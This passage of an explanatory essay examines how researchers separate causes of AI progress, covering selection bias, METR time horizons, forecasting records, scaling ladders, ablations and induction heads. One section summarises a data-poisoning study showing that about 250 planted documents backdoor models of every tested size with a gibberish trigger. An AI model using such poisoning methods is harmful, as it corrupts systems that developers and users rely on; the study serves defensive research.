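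Companies with good data engineering often have good algorithms too, which suggests a positive correlation. But a company whose algorithms already put it ahead has less reason to pay for a huge dataset, which suggests a negative one.

Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' collection. In the simulations, data efficiency grew by 45 per cent a year, about half of what Ho and colleagues had found, and only the correlation between ε and the logarithm of dataset size varied.

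| Laboratories with better algorithms | Correlation | Estimate of β | Estimated progress (true value 45 per cent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| use more data | 0.5 | too high | 16.5 per cent |
| use less data | −0.5 | too low | 93 per cent |

These figures are illustrations, because the sizes of the errors depend on how much laboratories differ in quality, which Whitfill had to assume. But they show that a fairly ordinary correlation can make the same history look like slow or very fast progress.

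Two estimates of β give some evidence about which case is real. β was about 0.37 in experiments that kept the algorithms fixed and varied the data, and it is 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' historical data. Selection cannot affect the experimental value, because nobody was choosing the data in response to better algorithms. If selection made the historical value too low, progress is overstated, by a factor of about nine (0.37 divided by 0.04) in Whitfill's "first-pass" estimate. Whitfill adds that the two values could differ for many other reasons.

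Whitfill's own formulas suggest that most of the gap must indeed have another cause. Selection biases β_year as well as β, and the factor of nine leaves this out. Let *a* be the true rate of progress, *g* the growth rate of datasets, and *r* the covariance of ln *D* with ε, divided by the variance of ln *D* around its time trend. The formulas then reduce to

estimated β = β(1 + *r*)
estimated progress = (*a* − *rg*)/(1 + *r*)

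With *a* at 0.45 and *g* at about 0.95, an *r* of 0.25 gives 17 per cent and an *r* of −0.25 gives 92 per cent, close to the simulated results. So datasets in the collection grew at roughly 0.95 a year on the logarithmic scale. For selection to reduce β from 0.37 to 0.04, *r* would have to be −0.89. Combined with the estimated progress of 0.9 a year, this gives a true rate of about −0.75, which would mean that algorithms became much worse every year. If algorithms did not get worse, selection can account for a true β of no more than about 0.08. The calculation is rough because it ignores model size, but it makes it unlikely that selection alone caused a ninefold overstatement.

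Ho and colleagues explain the gap differently. About 80 per cent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues diverge at smaller and larger scales, but their slopes are similar over most of that range, so data from it cannot easily distinguish the exponents. Ho and colleagues also checked whether omitting a floor below which loss cannot fall had caused the gap, but adding one barely changed the exponents.

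Whitfill's qualitative objection still holds. The eight-month figure describes well how efficiency changed over time in the published record, but as an estimate of the effect of better algorithms, it has an error of unknown sign that its confidence interval does not include. Whitfill recommends using either experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, or historical events that changed a laboratory's compute without affecting the quality of its algorithms. Ablations are a practical version of such experiments.

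### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI today plots models' time horizons against their release dates, not against compute. It comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

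METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model makes six attempts at every task, with software that lets it use tools. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the probability of success is

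*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. METR reports an 80 per cent horizon too, which is shorter.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time a model can work unaided. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. When it succeeded, it was probably several times faster than a person, as AI agents typically are.

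From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its estimates in early 2026, reported faster recent growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it noted that few of the tasks were still too hard for the newest models. By May 2026 the test was too easy to measure the best models well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

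In November 2026, METR published another update, with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is still about 3.6 months. At the old doubling time of seven months, a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025 would have reached 40 hours only around the start of 2028.

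The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope, and therefore the doubling time. This could happen if METR's harder tasks attracted more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

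Analysis choices also affect estimates more near the top of the range. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons more than earlier ones. The correction lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent.

Equal steps on the vertical axis can represent unequal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Some of the trend's shape comes from using human time as the unit rather than from changes in how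 fast models improved.

METR's original tasks also have clear goals that a program can check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so using it more could raise the horizon faster than it raises performance at work in general. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of the tasks requiring judgement that METR added in November. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the METR-style estimates from models' general capability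 scores and the companies measured a different mix of work. Even so, gaps this large are a good reason not to read the trend as a forecast of how much work AI can take over.

### The record of trend forecasts

Extending a recent trend has worked well for forecasting benchmark scores, though, and people who expected progress to slow have mostly been wrong. The writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

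In August 2025, Todd joined a panel of forecasters, most of whom expected models to reach three hours on METR's 80 per cent horizon by the end of 2026. Models reached three hours in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which seemed on track in October. His forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was much less accurate. He predicted that models would reach 32 per cent by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

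Todd attributes the misses to his uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last or progress would return to its earlier pace. He often predicted something halfway between, and the faster trend continued. His explanation is useful because it does not involve any cause of AI progress. Someone who had drawn a straight line through the most recent points, with no idea why they were rising, would have made better predictions.

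Forecasters had more trouble when there was no trend to extrapolate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had estimated a 7 per cent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

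Forecasts over a single year have been better than Todd's account might suggest. Epoch AI, a research group, compared median predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and models scored 40.7. They were also close on several other benchmarks. Their only large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their prediction was 20 points too low. Todd's cases cover a longer period and include more of the recent acceleration.

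A trend forecaster still has to choose which stretch of the past to extend, and the data do not determine that choice. METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, although the early part of such a curve also looks exponential. Knowing what drives the trend makes the choice easier. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. The pace had not slowed by November 2026.

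### Forecasts under slower compute growth

Extending the line also assumes that whatever drove it will keep growing at the same rate, but compute growth may slow. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what would happen to METR's trend if compute growth slowed towards 2030, as OpenAI's spending plans implied. They needed a causal model to answer this, so they built one with two links.

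In the first link, the horizon *H* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of algorithms *A*. If the dependence is a power law with exponent γ, then

growth of *H* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

where growth means the growth rate of the logarithm. The other link explains where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of innovation, in which the rate of new ideas depends on research effort and on how hard ideas have become to find. They assume that research effort consists entirely of experimental compute *E*, the compute that laboratories spend on trying things out. In the long run, the growth of *A* is then a constant κ times the growth of *E*. If training and experimental compute grow together, everything combines into

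growth of *H* = γ(1 + κ) × growth of compute

so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The forecast applies the ratio between the two growth rates in OpenAI's history to the company's projected spending, which slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Higher milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

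Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but hardly in training method. A single slope for all the families and benchmarks explained 91 per cent of the variation in log horizon within them, and 95 per cent after adjusting for how efficiently each model had divided its compute between size and data. The slope, γ, was about 0.45. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. Allowing for the flattening lengthened the delays, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon.

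This is sensible evidence, but it concerns only the link from training compute to the horizon. The forecast depends just as heavily on the assumption that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, which this evidence does not test. Compute, staff, data and algorithms all grew together historically, so the record fits that assumption but also fits several rival explanations. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming this, and that the assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster without more hardware.

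Another version of the analysis includes the contribution of human researchers. It uses estimates for OpenAI that put the weight of labour at about two-thirds and κ at about 0.95, with staff numbers growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The small difference is reassuring only if research labour continues to grow slowly. If AI systems do more of the research, effective labour can grow much faster than the number of employees, and slower compute growth would matter less.

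The model was built on a horizon that doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and the proof that γ is constant assumes that steady rate. The doubling time has since roughly halved, which calls the model into question. For proportionality to hold, compute would also have had to grow about twice as fast, but the OpenAI projection had it growing at about its historical pace until 2028. If OpenAI kept to that plan, something other than the quantity of compute sped up the trend.

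Reinforcement learning and AI research labour are two candidates. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that more AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute. Davidson takes this to rule out the strongest versions of the view that compute is the bottleneck, but accepts that it could become one later. If Davidson is right, the forecast delays probably overstate the effect of a slowdown in compute alone.

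A deliberate slowdown raises a further difficulty because it changes the process that produced the trend. If a government limits the compute used in any single training run but does not restrict experiments, then in Whitfill and colleagues' equations *C* stops growing while *E* keeps growing. With κ at 0.95, horizon growth falls by about half, since 1/1.95 is 0.51. In the version without labour, a limit on all compute would stop horizon growth. The effects of these two policies cannot be separated using the historical trend, because training and experimental compute rose together over the same period.

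Laboratories would also respond to slower compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues argue that hiring may slow too, since both depend on the same investment. That is reasonable if compute growth slows because investors lose interest. Under a legal limit on compute, however, laboratories would still have the money and good reason to spend it on researchers, data and more efficient methods. Past growth in algorithmic efficiency happened when laboratories could usually buy more hardware, so it may be a poor guide to how fast efficiency would improve when they could not.

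## Training experiments that change one thing

Historical records cannot cleanly separate the effects of compute and algorithms when both grew together, but researchers can separate them in experiments by setting each one themselves. They usually use a scaling ladder, in which they train the same recipe at several small sizes, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they want to build. Because they choose each model's size and keep the recipe the same, a newer dataset or a more skilled developer cannot explain why the larger models did better. This gives the ladder strong internal validity but leaves its external validity open.

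### How a scaling ladder works

Many ladders follow a design from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study, often called Chinchilla after the model that DeepMind built on its conclusions. Researchers fix a compute budget and spend it on several models of different sizes. A larger model uses more compute per token, so it sees less text. Models that are too small lack capacity and models that are too large get too little training, so loss plotted against size forms a U. The lowest point gives the best size for that budget. After repeating this for several budgets, the researchers fit a formula such as

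*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* and *D* are again parameters and training tokens, and *E* is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. When compute *C* is fixed at about 6*ND*, loss is lowest where one per cent more parameters would help exactly as much as one per cent more tokens. It follows that

best *N* ∝ *C*^(β/(α+β)) and *L* − *E* ∝ *C*^(−αβ/(α+β))

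In one set of estimates used in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024), α is 0.348 and β is 0.366. With these values, the best model size grows as *C*^0.51, and ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above *E*. This reduction estimates the causal effect of ten times the compute for a laboratory that keeps its data and methods and divides the compute in the best way.

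### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues also ran controlled experiments, but their advice on how to divide compute between model size and text turned out to be wrong. They found that as compute *C* increases, the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of text as *C*^0.27, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues found about *C*^0.5 for both. Under the Kaplan rule, a thousandfold increase in compute means 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as much text. Under the Hoffmann rule, it means about 32 times as much of each. Developers relied on the Kaplan rule to choose the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, then outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

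In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the mistake, then corrected one detail after another to trace its causes. They analysed more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. A set-up close to the original gave an exponent near 0.88, the value Kaplan and colleagues had measured before their adjustment for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

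| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.835 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.497 |

Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by the last layer, which turns a model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This understated total compute by roughly 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. Their 3,000-step warm-up, during which the learning rate rises, took about 1.6 billion tokens at every model size, often more than the best training run for a small model. Small models therefore needed extra text to get through the warm-up, which made the best amount of text seem to grow slowly with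 compute. The batches were also too large for small models, which made only a few hundred updates. Correcting the learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, moved the exponent by only 0.03.

Taken literally, "change one thing" means keeping the warm-up fixed. The runs measured a real effect of scale, but under a scaling recipe that handicapped the small models. This problem did not show in the quality of the fit. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the misleading power law had an R² of 0.999, slightly higher than the corrected law's 0.997.

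Pearce and Song attribute most of the difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding parameters, which turn each token into numbers. Embeddings make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, but their share shrinks as models grow. When they are excluded, the best model size for a given amount of compute does not follow a power law at small scales, although a power law still fits quite well over a limited range. Pearce and Song simulated results from the Chinchilla formula using Kaplan and colleagues' counting method and model sizes, and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they did not.

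Counting thus explains nearly the whole gap in Pearce and Song's analysis, but only 0.13 of the 0.34 drop in Porian and colleagues' sequence of corrections. The two teams were explaining different figures (0.73 and 0.88), and each correction's effect can depend on the order in which researchers make them. In both accounts, the errors arise in the smallest models, where details that hardly matter in a large model can dominate. These details are easy to miss in published work, and Li and colleagues found that 15 of the 51 papers they surveyed did not explain how they had counted parameters or FLOP.

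### Tuning the small models

In a more recent study, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) concluded that how parameters are counted is a minor issue. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. They counted parameters in six ways, and each gave a reasonable law. The results depended most on how many combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 combinations no law was visible, and with 16 there was still too much noise to estimate one. The law became clear at 64 but was accurate only at 256.

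Small models need more searching because fewer settings work well for them. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9 per cent came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss for the 4-million-parameter model, compared with 28.1 per cent for the 134-million-parameter model. If researchers search equally hard at every size, the small models end up further from their best loss. The curve is then too steep, because part of the apparent gain from size comes from easier tuning. Porian and colleagues also found that better warm-up and optimiser settings lowered the loss considerably at small scales but only slightly at larger ones.

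Models of these sizes take little enough compute to tune thoroughly. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. But thorough tuning does not make distant extrapolation reliable. They fitted several laws, each to a separate sample of 128 runs, and the laws gave similar predictions near the data but different ones far beyond it. At large scales the forecast depends mainly on the irreducible loss *E*, and the losses of small models are too far above *E* to determine its value.

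Their comparison of two Transformer designs shows how this can affect a decision. A Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, contains normalisation layers that keep its internal values in a stable range. Designers can put these layers before each main block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Pre-norm scaled better over the sizes that Lourie and colleagues trained. When they let each design have its own irreducible loss, post-norm's fitted curve overtook pre-norm's at some larger size. When they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. The extrapolation alone could not settle the choice, and they sensibly preferred pre-norm because it was easier to tune and had done better at the sizes they tested.

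The choice of formula can matter as much as the noise, especially when there are few runs to fit. The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for parameters and tokens, while Kaplan and colleagues' version lets the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with a similar interaction. When both the Chinchilla formula and this new one were fitted to the full grid of one collection of runs, their errors on the most distant extrapolations were similar, at 2.5 for Chinchilla and 2.3 for the new formula. When they were fitted to only an L-shaped selection of those runs, the errors were 9.8 for Chinchilla and 1.6 for the new formula.

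### Forecasts checked against a large run

König and colleagues report that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from a ladder of runs that used about 1,000 times less compute. This is direct evidence of external validity over three orders of magnitude of compute, but for one recipe, because DeepSeek's scaling law held only as long as the mix of pretraining data stayed the same.

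Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, was a harder case because its developers did change the data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It has 8 billion parameters and passes its predictions through a module of human-understandable concepts. The researchers trained small versions at four compute budgets, with four to six sizes at each, and fitted a Chinchilla-type formula. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61 nats (units based on natural logarithms) at the 7.6 × 10²² FLOP used for the large model. The actual loss was 2.72, so the prediction was 0.11 too low. A straight line on logarithmic axes predicted 2.25, which was 0.47 too low.

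The straight line failed for much the same reason that Kaplan and colleagues' law did. The concept module accounts for about 89 per cent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. The smallest models therefore performed poorly for their compute, which made the fitted line too steep. The Chinchilla formula accommodated this distortion because its curve can bend towards an irreducible loss. Its estimate of that loss was imprecise, at 1.94 with a 90 per cent interval from 0.14 to 2.47.

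Because loss falls slowly with compute, closing the 0.11-nat error would take about 1.8 times as much compute, even on the straight line's steeper slope. Some of the error may come from the data. The small runs used only real web text from one corpus, while the large run added synthetic text, code, mathematics and academic writing. The test also appears to have been retrospective, since Madsen and colleagues refitted both formulas without the large model and then compared the results. A forecast published before training would be stronger evidence, because nobody could choose the formula after seeing which one worked.

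Madsen and colleagues made similar forecasts for four measures of interpretability. One measure tracks how much information the model's labelled concepts share with the unlabelled ones it learned by itself, and lower is better. A formula based on compute alone predicted 2.16 for Steerling-8B. A formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens fitted the small models better, with an R² of 0.94 instead of 0.75, but its prediction of 0.62 was further from the actual value of 1.55. The large model therefore looked better than expected under the first formula and worse than expected under the second.

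### From loss to task scores

People mostly want to know what a model can do, which loss measures only indirectly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to loss with a simple formula. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly enough for the formula to fit well. On the others, scores jumped, fell as loss improved, changed direction, or were mostly noise.

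A trend found in one laboratory may also be missing in another. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two projects had used, and found clearly different trends on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean curve in one project but went up and down in the other, which used fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The BoolQ result suggests that the 39 per cent partly reflects how researchers run these studies. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques could make more tasks predictable.

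Comparing datasets by loss is harder still, because the answer depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues looked at models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, and their scores on the question-answering test CoQA. RedPajama appeared to be the better training data when they measured loss on C4, but C4 appeared better when they measured loss on computer code, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

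Lourie is also the first author of the 2026 study with Cho and colleagues, which offers a partial solution. It relies on evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when their sizes and architectures differ. A researcher comparing two architectures can then choose the one that reaches each loss with less compute, without forecasting any task score. When the researchers checked this, pre-norm and post-norm models fell on the same line relating loss to performance on several tasks. They had to choose tasks that small models can partly do, such as the easier questions of the science test ARC, so the check provides little evidence about harder abilities. They also acknowledge that changing the data breaks the correspondence, so experiments on data still lack a dependable small-scale measure.

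A ladder of increasingly large models may establish how much ten times the compute lowers loss, but not whether it adds 8 points to a benchmark score or none. If an ability appears only above some size, smaller models trained the same way give no direct evidence about it, although fine-tuning can sometimes make the ability appear at a smaller size, as it did for MMLU.

### Testing where algorithmic progress came from

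Controlled training can also test which methods produced a gain, a question the historical data left unsettled. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain by training models with and without the methods that could have produced it.

They started with ablations on a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the better version reduces the compute needed to reach that loss.

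| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | | under 1.05 |

None of these gains reaches a factor of two, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with four components reverted to older versions. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard network for language before Transformers. Here multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The shortfall is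 a factor of about 2.7 in both comparisons, so nearly all of it arises among the four Transformer components. The exact size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the four components gave a combined gain of 2.7 when Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves instead of fitted scaling laws.

Their explanation is that the parts of a recipe are adapted to each other. They compare it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. An ablation measures how much a modern recipe loses when one component is removed, which can be more than the component added when developers first adopted it. Multiplying the results of such ablations counts some of the benefit more than once.

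The list leaves out several methods that are hard to test in small models. Gundlach and colleagues take estimates for these from other studies, with gains of about 2x for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3x for better data and 1.6x for better tokenisers. Even with these included, the total gain at small scale is about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

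They then looked for methods whose benefit grows with compute. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to each family. The exponents were 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro version and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the newer components give a roughly constant advantage. The LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. Setting the two losses equal gives

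LSTM compute ∝ (Transformer compute)^(0.093/0.067)

The ratio of the exponents is about 1.39, so the Transformer's advantage grows as its compute to the power 0.39. The advantage therefore increases about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. Within the measured range, it grew from 7.9 to 29.

The other method that depends on scale is the change from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule. Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and calculated, without training any models, how much compute a developer following the Kaplan rule would have wasted. They acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers used, so this calculation is not causal evidence.

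At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute typical of notable models in 2023, the extrapolated gains are 352-fold for moving from the LSTM to a Transformer scaled by the Kaplan rule, 3.7-fold for adopting the Chinchilla rule and 2.6-fold for everything else, which multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, account for 88 per cent of this total, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent. These are shares of the reconstructed gain, not of Ho and colleagues' estimate, which is 6.5 times larger. The difference could come from better data, methods outside the study or errors in either figure.

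The 3,360 figure comes from tiny models. The smallest Transformer has 1.6 million parameters, nearly all of them in the embeddings, because its vocabulary is 50,257 tokens and its internal width is 32. The largest model used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, holding the curves to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total then ranges from 485 to 35,860. Scale-dependent changes still account for most of it, so the split between scale-dependent and other changes is more robust than the total.

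The exponents could be off by that much. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of model, trying eight values at each of 11 widths in short trial runs, and mostly took other settings from earlier work. Lourie and colleagues needed a far more extensive search to get an accurate law at similar sizes. Gundlach and colleagues say that a more thorough search might improve the LSTM's scaling. They did check that a single-layer LSTM beat a two-layer one at every size, so the version they chose was not obviously weak. Training a few well-tuned LSTMs with 10²⁰ FLOP would test the claim much better than analyzing the small runs further.

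The growing advantage within the measured range is evidence against the constant factor in Ho and colleagues' formula. If a method helps more at high compute, buying more compute increases the measured gain from algorithms even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A limit on compute would stop the growth relative to the LSTM even if researchers still had new ideas.

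### Data poisoning and model size

The same approach works for safety outcomes when researchers can measure them in models of different sizes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to make a model misbehave. The researchers chose a low-stakes target behaviour, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase and writing normally otherwise.

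The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Larger models therefore saw more clean text, which would have made it impossible to tell the effect of model size from the effect of diluting the poison. To separate the two, they also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

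The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the 600-million-parameter model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If the attack had needed a fixed percentage, as earlier work assumed, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. Changing the amount of clean text while keeping model size fixed also made little difference.

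The effect varied somewhat between models. Souly and colleagues measured it as the rise in perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is, and counted any rise above 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise was about 240 for the smallest model and mostly between 400 and 500 for the others. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460. Larger models showed no sign of resisting the attack better in this range.

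Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. The main experiment tested models straight after pretraining. In a separate experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

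## Following a behaviour through one training run

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models to isolate the effect of poisoned documents, which nobody could afford to do with the largest models. Studying a single training run is far cheaper. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains, and researchers can test each one and plot the scores against the number of training steps. The checkpoints share a developer, architecture and dataset, which removes the confounders that affect comparisons of published models.

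Time is a confounder within a single training run. As training proceeds, the model is trained on more text, its loss falls, the learning rate follows its schedule and dozens of abilities improve. Any two of these will correlate whether or not they are causally connected. Testing more checkpoints does not help much, because they are successive states of one model, not independent cases.

A sudden bend in a curve is better evidence of a link than a steady rise, since few things change sharply at any given step. If two curves bend together in many models, coincidence is unlikely. But one change may have caused the other, or something else may have caused both. Researchers can only find out which by altering one and checking whether the other changes.

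### Induction heads and in-context learning

The classic example is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 Transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. The difference was under 0.15 nats at first, jumped to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there, in both small and large models.

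Induction heads formed during the same window. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds a previous occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever came after it. If a model has read "Mrs Dursley", it will predict "Dursley" the next time it reaches "Mrs". This normally takes two heads in different layers. The first records which token came before each position, and the second searches those records for the current token. A one-layer Transformer therefore cannot form induction heads, and the one-layer models never developed much in-context learning.

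Olsson and colleagues checked that no scheduled change in the learning rate, warm-up or weight decay coincided with the jump, and saw the same pattern when they trained some small models on a different dataset. The models' predictions also changed as one would expect from induction heads. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, they became better at predicting repeated names but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

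None of this rules out a common cause. The researchers suggest that models may learn at this point to combine their layers in general, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms for in-context learning possible. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so two changes could appear simultaneous when they were not.

They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head finds relevant tokens by comparing what it is looking for with a vector for each token, called a key. In the modified models, the key at position *j* also includes some of the previous token's key:

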